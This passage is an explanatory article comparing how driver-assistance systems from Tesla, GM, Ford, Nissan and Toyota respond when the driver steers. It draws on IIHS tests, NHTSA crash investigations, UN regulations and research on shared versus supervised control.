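Suppose the driver in the truck example moves left within her lane, passes the truck, and wants the automation to steer again. What she has to do next depends on the car.

In a Ford with BlueCruise or a Nissan with ProPILOT Assist, she can simply stop steering.

Mueller and colleagues write that in a GM car with Super Cruise, the driver has to steer back to the middle of the lane, and the system can then resume if it detects the lane lines. IIHS rated Super Cruise poor, even though it can come back on without a button press, because the test driver lets go near the edge of the lane, where the system won't resume. IIHS describes a poor system as one the driver has to reactivate, which fits Tesla's system better than GM's.

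In a Tesla with Autopilot, her steering cancels Autosteer, Tesla's name for its lane centering, but the car keeps controlling its speed. She has to turn Autosteer back on after each truck she steers past.

These results come from cars of model years 2021 to 2024. IIHS expected carmakers to improve their systems quickly, in some cases with a simple software update, so a Ford, Nissan or GM car sold in 2026 may respond differently even if its system has the same name.

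### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can follow a route through city streets, turn at intersections and change lanes under the driver's supervision. IIHS tested a 2023 beta version, which switched off when the driver steered. In July 2026, the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the New Zealand owner's manual for the Model Y still listed manual steering as one of three ways to disengage the system, along with pressing the brake pedal and pressing a scroll button on the steering wheel.

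A Tesla driver can press the gas pedal to speed up while the automation stays on, and the manual suggests pressing it lightly to "assist the system" if the car hesitates at a stop sign. She can also use the turn signal to request a lane change or a turn. So the driver can influence the car's speed and route, but not its position in the lane, without turning off the automation. If the car begins a lane change she doesn't want, the turn signal may not cancel it, and the manual tells her to intervene with the steering wheel or other controls.

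If the cabin camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car displays a request to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. She has to turn it hard enough for the car to detect the force but not hard enough to take over the steering. As with the older Autopilot reminders, this torque doesn't help steer the car.

### What the US regulator found

During an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024, investigators from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) drove Teslas and cars with rival systems to compare how they responded to steering. According to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, unlike the other systems tested, and then deactivated Autosteer. NHTSA concluded that this design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

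A driver who wants to move over in a Tesla therefore gets some of the drawbacks of both methods. She has to push against the automation, as with shared control, but loses its help if she pushes hard enough to steer. NHTSA doesn't say how much torque it took to steer. It based its conclusion about discouraging drivers on expert judgment from evaluating the vehicles, rather than on measurements of how often people steer.

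NHTSA's account of the rival systems doesn't match the IIHS results. NHTSA reported that these systems suspended lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it without further action from the driver. In the IIHS test, a system that resumed lane centering this way within three seconds would have been rated acceptable or marginal for cooperative steering, but none of the 14 systems received either rating.

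NHTSA's and IIHS's findings may differ for several reasons. NHTSA doesn't name the rivals, so it may have tested different cars. Its drivers may also have steered harder than IIHS allows, which could also explain why Kim and colleagues found that five of nine brands switch off steering support when the driver overrides it, while IIHS found this at only two of nine carmakers. Or NHTSA and IIHS may have described the same behavior differently. IIHS counts lane centering as active even if its support weakens while the driver steers, and drivers would find it hard to tell very weak support from none.

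The disagreement matters a great deal for Abbink's case for haptic shared control, which relies on what drivers feel through the wheel. If the motor stops applying torque whenever the driver steers, she gets the convenience of cooperative steering without this information. The disagreement hardly matters to someone who only wants to pass a truck without pressing buttons afterwards. Neither organization published the torque measurements needed to settle how much drivers can feel.

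### Crashes after accidental overrides

NHTSA also examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators set aside about half of them, because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

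- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145 crashes, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road.
- In 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident.

The accidental overrides are the most relevant to the steering design. The driver turns the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, perhaps without meaning to steer. Cruise control stays on and maintains the car's speed, so it can feel as if nothing has changed, even though nobody is steering. A driver who wrongly believes that Autosteer stays on when she steers has little reason to check.

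The car can leave its lane quickly. At 70 mph, a car pointing 1° away from the direction of the road moves about 55 centimeters sideways every second. If it starts in the middle of the lane, with 90 centimeters on each side, it reaches the line in less than two seconds. NHTSA analyzed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

Lane centering that stayed on, or came back on by itself, might have prevented some of these crashes by steering the car back to the middle of the lane once the driver stopped turning the wheel. It's impossible to say how many, because NHTSA gives no comparable count for cars with cooperative steering. The agency also attributes the crashes to Autopilot's design combined with driver inattention. An attentive driver would usually have noticed the drift and corrected it. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, compared with 13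 of the 211 frontal crashes.

Some drivers in the frontal crashes did little to avoid them. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. In a set of 135 incidents, 78 percent of drivers either didn't steer or began to steer less than a second before the impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. But crash counts leave out drivers who steered away in time, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often Tesla drivers fail to react.

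They also cannot separate the effect of Autopilot's steering from that of its driver monitoring. NHTSA described a mismatch between Autopilot's high control authority, which encouraged drivers to trust it, and its weak measures for keeping them attentive. A car with cooperative steering and equally weak monitoring might have had many of the same frontal crashes.

### Making the switch-off more obvious

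Tesla responded to the investigation with the recall of December 2023. To address drivers not realizing that Autosteer is off, the remedy included what NHTSA describes as an optional setting that lets drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull. With this setting, a steering override cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realize that she has to steer.

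The setting makes traded control clearer but doesn't make the steering more cooperative. It could plausibly prevent some of the crashes that follow accidental overrides, but a driver who deliberately moves over for a truck now loses both kinds of support and may be even less inclined to steer. The setting was not the default on existing cars that received the update.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. It listed 20 crashes in cars with the remedy and was also concerned about the results of its own preliminary tests. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

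In September 2026, Tesla took a different approach to accidental overrides. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) reports that version 14.3.9 of Full Self-Driving can switch itself on when a collision is imminent and automatic emergency braking may not be enough. It can also do so if the driver appears to be heavily distracted or to have disengaged the system by accident. The release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* also mention unintentional disengagement.

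If this feature works as Tesla describes, it could stop a car from drifting out of its lane seconds after an accidental override. But the system has to infer whether the driver meant to take over. A camera that watches her may help. If the system infers wrongly, a driver who thinks she is steering alone will feel the wheel turn against her, which is the mode confusion that switching off the automated steering is supposed to prevent. So far, these are Tesla's own claims from its release notes, and they still need independent testing.

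### UN rules on overriding

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers vehicle regulations that the European Union and many other countries apply. UN Regulation No 79, the older of the two that cover lane centering, requires that the driver be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. Both a Ford whose assistance stays on when the driver steers and a Tesla whose assistance switches off could meet this requirement.

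In 2016, draft provisions for Regulation 79 required designers to suppress "excessive intervention", such as excessive steering torque, so that the driver could still steer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), the carmakers' international association, OICA, proposed objective thresholds. A numerical limit would be easier to test than "excessive", and it would cap the haptic authority of any system that stays on while the driver steers.

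UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It came into force on September 22, 2024, and lets carmakers seek approval for systems that go beyond the limits of Regulation 79. It defines driver override as "any action taken by the driver to temporarily intervene on the assistance", whether by steering, braking, accelerating or using the transmission. The word "temporarily" suggests that an override doesn't have to end the assistance, but the definition doesn't require carmakers to keep lane centering active while the driver steers.

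The regulation also defines "on" more broadly. A system in "on" mode can be active or on stand-by, and on stand-by it doesn't control steering or speed. Lane centering that stops steering while the driver steers and then resumes could count as on the whole time under these definitions. IIHS would say that it had temporarily disengaged.

Buyers should therefore be careful with advertisements for cars that accept steering "without switching off". This could mean that the motor keeps guiding the driver's hands, or only that she won't have to press a button afterwards to turn the system back on. IIHS found that BMW's system in the 2023–24 X1 and Mercedes-Benz's in the 2022–23 C-Class already stayed on when the driver steered, so the feature would not be entirely new for those brands. A newer system from either company would need its own test, ideally one that measures the torque at the wheel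 and includes firmer steering.

UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that drivers would benefit from a uniform standard for how these systems communicate and how people can override them. Without one, a driver who switches from a Nissan to a Tesla has to learn that the small correction she used to make beside trucks now turns off the automated steering. By May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs had listed two further series of amendments to Regulation 171, with more proposals under discussion, including one on steering support.

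## Why most carmakers chose automation that the driver supervises

All 14 systems that IIHS tested can steer by themselves while the driver supervises, and 11 of them stay on when the driver steers. All nine carmakers chose to let the car steer alone, and Tesla and GM made a separate decision to stop lane centering when the driver turns the wheel. A good reason for the first decision may not be a reason for the second.

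Toyota has publicly explained some of its thinking. Most of the reasons proposed for the other carmakers come from researchers or are inferences from what the companies sell.

### Relief from steering

When Toyota introduced Lane Tracing Assist, its lane-centering system, the reasons it gave included improving convenience and easing the driver's burden.

Haptic shared control offers less of this. Abbink concedes that drivers who share the steering can't let go of the controls and do something else, but says they shouldn't do so under traded control either. He is right that they shouldn't read messages, but Ford's BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. A carmaker that sold only continuous sharing couldn't offer that.

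This doesn't explain why a system would switch off when the driver steers, since BlueCruise allows hands-free driving and still stays on when she steers within the lane. Hands-free driving also can't be the whole appeal of supervised automation, because Nissan, Volvo and Tesla have all sold versions that require hands on the wheel. In the IIHS surveys, more US drivers preferred hands-on lane centering than hands-free, yet most owners wanted the system to handle things by itself. The main selling point may therefore be relief from steering, and a driver who has to steer all the time gets much less of it.

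### Steps toward self-driving

Supervised automation can also look like the natural next product for a company that hopes to sell self-driving cars. De Winter describes half a century of progress in which cruise control took over speed control, adaptive cruise control became able to stop the car, and newer systems let drivers do other things on certain stretches of highway. A company on this path automates one task at a time and leaves the driver to supervise what the car can't yet do reliably.

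Abbink says engineers tend to believe that more data and smarter neural networks will soon make human input unnecessary. He points out that an airplane took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, yet airliners still need two pilots. When the COVID-19 pandemic kept test drivers away, the main developers of "driverless" cars had to suspend operations.

A company that expects to build a self-driving car could still have its customers share the steering in the meantime. Abbink notes that sharing and trading control are two ways to connect a driver to the same automation. He quotes Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute, as saying that the technology for self-driving cars can also go into cars that people drive. But supervision may give engineers clearer evidence of progress. They can count how often the driver has to take over from a car that steers alone, whereas if both steer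 all the time, it is harder to tell whether the car would have managed by itself. This may be one reason carmakers chose supervision, but that is only an inference.

The SAE levels may have encouraged the same way of thinking, because they describe which driving tasks the automation performs, not how a person and a motor perform one together. At a conference in June 2018, Ryan Eustice, who led automated driving at Toyota Research Institute, said Toyota's Guardian system didn't fit the scale. Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* quotes him as saying the definitions are about "removing or relieving the driver from the task". He wasn't asking SAE to change them, and he didn't say they had influenced what carmakers build.

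A company that wants to advertise a higher level on the SAE scale has to automate more of the driving, and keeping the driver involved doesn't raise a system's level. But the scale can't explain why some systems switch off when the driver steers. BlueCruise and Autopilot are both Level 2, yet they respond to the driver's steering in opposite ways, so a buyer who compares them only by level will miss this difference.

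### Switching off to prevent confusion

The usual argument for a system that switches off when the driver turns the wheel is that it prevents mode confusion. If turning the wheel always ended the steering support, the driver would at least know that she was in charge afterward. Mueller and colleagues cite other researchers for this argument, including de Winter and colleagues, rather than Tesla or GM.

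Most Tesla and GM owners in the IIHS survey wrongly believed that their systems stayed on after the driver overrode them. These owners might still notice a sound or a change on the display when the system switches off, but the crashes that NHTSA linked to accidental overrides suggest that some drivers don't notice in time.

Mode confusion also can't be why most carmakers chose supervised automation, since most of them sell systems that stay on when the driver steers. Tesla and GM may have found it simpler to build systems that switch off, because their engineers don't have to decide how to combine the driver's torque with the motor's.

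### Torque that drivers dislike

Researchers have long known that drivers can find a control that pushes back unpleasant. De Winter cites a 1996 study in which drivers found the counterforce on a gas pedal uncomfortable. This discomfort and drivers' low trust in lane-keeping assistance give carmakers a reason to avoid features that push back.

But drivers complain about other kinds of automation too. De Winter and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which people gave reasons for not using adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Some said the system annoyed or distracted them, and others said they could stay in the lane themselves. Only some of these complaints could be about torque.

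The strength and timing of the torque also matter. In comments after a simulator experiment by George and colleagues, participants said they felt less in control when the wheel resisted their steering, and more in control when subtle guidance matched what they wanted to do. Carmakers could therefore reduce the annoyance by making the guidance gentler, as long as drivers can still feel it.

Drivers' annoyance at a steering wheel that resists them is also a weak explanation for why carmakers chose systems that switch off when the driver steers. NHTSA found that Tesla's Autopilot resisted the driver's steering before it switched off, so Tesla's customers felt the opposing torque anyway.

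### Automated lane changes

De Winter's objection about conflicts between driver and automation becomes more important as carmakers automate more maneuvers. Staying in a lane leaves one obvious path for both to follow, but an automated lane change also has to be timed, and the driver may want to move at a different moment.

Toyota's Teammate Advanced Drive is a partial counterexample. According to Toyota, it can change lanes, merge and overtake on the highway while the driver supervises. IIHS rated its cooperative steering good. So a carmaker can automate lane changes and still let the driver steer within the lane. But the IIHS test didn't cover a disagreement between the driver and the automation during a lane change, which is the case that worries de Winter.

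Designers could avoid many of these conflicts by having the driver approve a lane change before it starts, for instance with the turn signal. She and the motor could then steer together toward the lane she had approved. This wouldn't help if she changed her mind halfway, or if a car appeared in that lane after she had approved the move.

### Small gains and no mandate

De Winter argues that haptic shared control brings too little benefit over manual driving for anyone to require it. In one of his car-following experiments, drivers' time gap to the car ahead typically varied slightly more with a haptic gas pedal (by 0.49 to 0.55 seconds) than without one (by 0.48 seconds). European regulators require automatic emergency braking, but not continuous guidance in ordinary driving.

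Petermeijer explains that emergency braking is easier to mandate than lane guidance because a car can establish fairly easily that a crash is about to happen and that braking hard is the best response. If the car does nothing, a bad outcome is certain. Lane guidance acts long before that point, when the driver may be safe and have a good reason to be where she is.

The small gains from continuous guidance explain why carmakers prefer lane centering better than the lack of a mandate does, since regulators require neither. A customer can tell within minutes that a car steers itself, but she might never notice that guidance had moved her a few centimeters closer to the middle of the lane. If the main benefit of guidance is that she catches a rare error by the automation, a test drive won't show it.

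### Toyota Guardian

Toyota announced an alternative to supervision years ago. Its researchers work on both "Chauffeur", automation that replaces the driver, and "Guardian", automation that helps prevent crashes while a person drives. In a white paper, Toyota (2022) said it believed Guardian could save more lives sooner, before Chauffeur came to market.

Eustice's reasons in 2018 were close to Abbink's. He said that people quickly trust automation too much and "mentally zone out", and that Level 2 and 3 systems still need them to play some part. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, he thought manual driving was stimulating enough to keep people engaged, and he wanted Guardian to do the same "all the time". Some senior people at a major carmaker therefore accepted much of the case against having drivers supervise automation.

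In a January 2019 speech at the CES technology show, which Toyota published, Pratt compared Guardian to a fighter jet. The pilot moves the stick, and a computer translates the pilot's intent into movements that keep the aircraft stable and within safe limits. In a car with Guardian, the driver would feel fully in control most of the time. As she approached the edge of what the automation calculated to be safe, it would start nudging her back. Pratt called this "blended envelope control" and said it was "not a discrete on-off switch".

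In one demonstration, a vehicle came out from behind a row of parked cars, too suddenly for the test car to stop in its lane. Guardian warned the driver, steered into the next lane, and quickly returned to avoid an obstruction ahead. Toyota's engineers also recreated a three-car crash that one of their test vehicles had recorded on Interstate 80 in California. They found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the other cars. Pratt said a driver with Guardian would never clip a cone on a slalom course, whatever she did with the controls.

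Guardian would keep the driver steering, as Abbink recommends, but unlike haptic shared control, it would give her no guidance far from the edge of the safe area. She might therefore learn little about what the automation can and can't detect. Near the edge, the automation would have very high authority if she really couldn't hit a cone, which would help when it was right but be dangerous when it was wrong. Eustice acknowledged that the problem is much harder on the road than in the air, because the safe area depends on predicting what other cars and pedestrians will do as well as on the vehicle's physics.

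### What Toyota put on sale

Claims Journal's *Toyota Plans to Share Self-Driving Crash Avoidance Technology* (2019) reported that Guardian was due on the road in the early 2020s. Pratt also promised to offer it to other carmakers. He planned to make it standard on the e-Palette, Toyota's vehicle for transport services, where it would act as a second check on any company's self-driving system.

After the start of the pandemic, MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* described Guardian as still "being refined" at Toyota Research Institute. John Leonard, an MIT professor working with the institute, showed how it would help an inattentive driver. Guardian would take over the driving and later offer to hand back control. This is traded control with the automation as the backup, rather than the blend Pratt described, although a driver who has fallen asleep cannot share the steering.

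According to Toyota Research Institute, Guardian and Chauffeur guide the company's research, while the "Mobility Teammate Concept" guides its product development. When Toyota launched Advanced Drive in Japan in 2021, it described the driver and the car as partners that protect each other, but it also said that drivers could leave the driving to the automation at times. Advanced Drive is a Level 2 system, so drivers have to supervise it, even though Toyota's own researchers had warned about drivers zoning out.

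Toyota also sells a system closer to continuous sharing. Proactive Driving Assist helps while a person drives, and Toyota Times, the company's news outlet, says it provides continuous steering assistance within the lane. According to the owner's manual, the car can brake and steer slightly to avoid getting too close to a pedestrian, a cyclist or a parked roadside vehicle, but it only brakes if a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing. J.D. Power's *What Is Proactive Driving Assist in a Lexus or Toyota?* says it works in normal, low-risk driving, well before the system that prepares the car for a likely collision activates.

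Toyota's Proactive Driving Assist shows that shared steering can reach the market even though its torque can annoy drivers and no mandate requires it. Toyota sells it as an aid for people who are driving, alongside lane centering for people who want to do less of the driving. A Toyota brochure (2024) describes the support as gentle and warns that it is no substitute for attentive driving. Continuous assistance doesn't necessarily make drivers more attentive. The system resembles a gentle version of Guardian, but it may not have come from the Guardian research.

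Technical difficulty may help explain why Guardian took longer than Toyota had planned. Avinash Balachandran of Toyota Research Institute said at the event MIT reported on that reaching 90 percent capability is relatively easy, but getting from there to 100 is very hard. A Guardian that was right only 90 percent of the time would sometimes steer against a driver who was doing nothing wrong. Carmakers can sell imperfect lane centering because they tell the driver to watch for errors and correct them.

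### Who bears the risk

Abbink's strongest argument about supervised automation is that drivers should share control for as long as they, and not the carmakers, are responsible when the automation fails. In 2022 he wrote that no carmaker accepted responsibility for accidents in its automated mode, and that only a few seemed to be committing to Level 3 or higher. De Winter cited Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system as a counterexample.

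The principle behind this is that people should be responsible only for what they can control. George and colleagues compare a driver, who has a lot of both control and responsibility, with a passenger on a train, who has much less of either. Partial automation upsets the balance, because the driver does less of the driving but remains legally responsible for all of it. They describe an ideal called meaningful human control, which sets two conditions:

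- **Tracking:** The automation's behavior should respond to the reasons of the relevant people. If the driver wants more room beside a truck, for example, the car should let her have it.
- **Tracing:** It should be possible to trace responsibility for what the automation does to at least one person. This could be someone at the carmaker or a regulator, as well as the driver.

A carmaker can easily name the driver as responsible in its terms of use, but it is harder to ensure that she can prevent a crash. After watching the car steer correctly for an hour, she may have two seconds to notice that it is heading for a motorcyclist.

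Abbink describes blaming a driver for failing to take over from the automation as "moral scapegoating" and cites a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues. In the study, 250 people each read one of five versions of a short story about a driver called Robyn. Her partially automated car drives well for a long time, then suddenly signals her to take over. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn is paying attention. In the other four, she has been distracted for either seconds or minutes, by using the entertainment system or by letting her mind wander. Participants rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were on a scale from 0 to 100.

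Participants blamed Robyn far more than the car or the manufacturer. They recognized that distraction made her less aware and less able to take over, but they blamed her more when she was distracted than when she was attentive, by an estimated 10 points, and didn't shift any blame to the manufacturer. It made no significant difference whether she had chosen to use the entertainment system or her mind had wandered. That result is the most troubling for supervised automation, because boredom can make people's minds wander even when they are trying to pay attention.

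In some versions of the story, an attentive driver might have prevented the crash, and many participants said that Robyn had accepted the job of supervising when she chose to use the car. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether people can do that job. Beckers and colleagues didn't tell participants how supervision affects attention. About four in five participants had rarely or never driven with partial automation, so their views might change with more experience.

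The study also didn't include a driver who shared the steering, so it can't show that sharing would make the blame fairer. Sharing might give Robyn a better chance to prevent the crash. But if she followed a push from the motor into another car, people might blame her even more, because she was steering.

Liability gives carmakers a strong reason to sell Level 2 automation instead of Level 3, since a Level 2 driver remains responsible at all times. It doesn't give them a reason to choose Level 2 over shared control, because a driver who shares the steering is responsible too. Shared control would be somewhat less convenient for the driver and give the carmaker no extra legal protection. This is an inference about incentives, but it fits what carmakers sell better than mode confusion or the lack of a mandate does.

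Supervised automation gives the driver a rest from steering and the carmaker a feature that is easy to sell. But the driver takes on legal responsibility for errors she may be badly placed to catch, and other people on the road bear some of the physical risk, which they haven't agreed to. The carmaker also takes on risk, as Tesla's recall of two million vehicles shows. De Winter would add that everyone on the road gains if the automation prevents more crashes than it causes.

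If shared control helps drivers catch errors, many of the people it protects will be in other cars or on motorcycles. But the buyer has to make the extra effort at the wheel, so she may reasonably prefer lane centering. Regulators and safety raters therefore have a reason to reward designs that keep drivers involved, as IIHS has begun to do in a small way.
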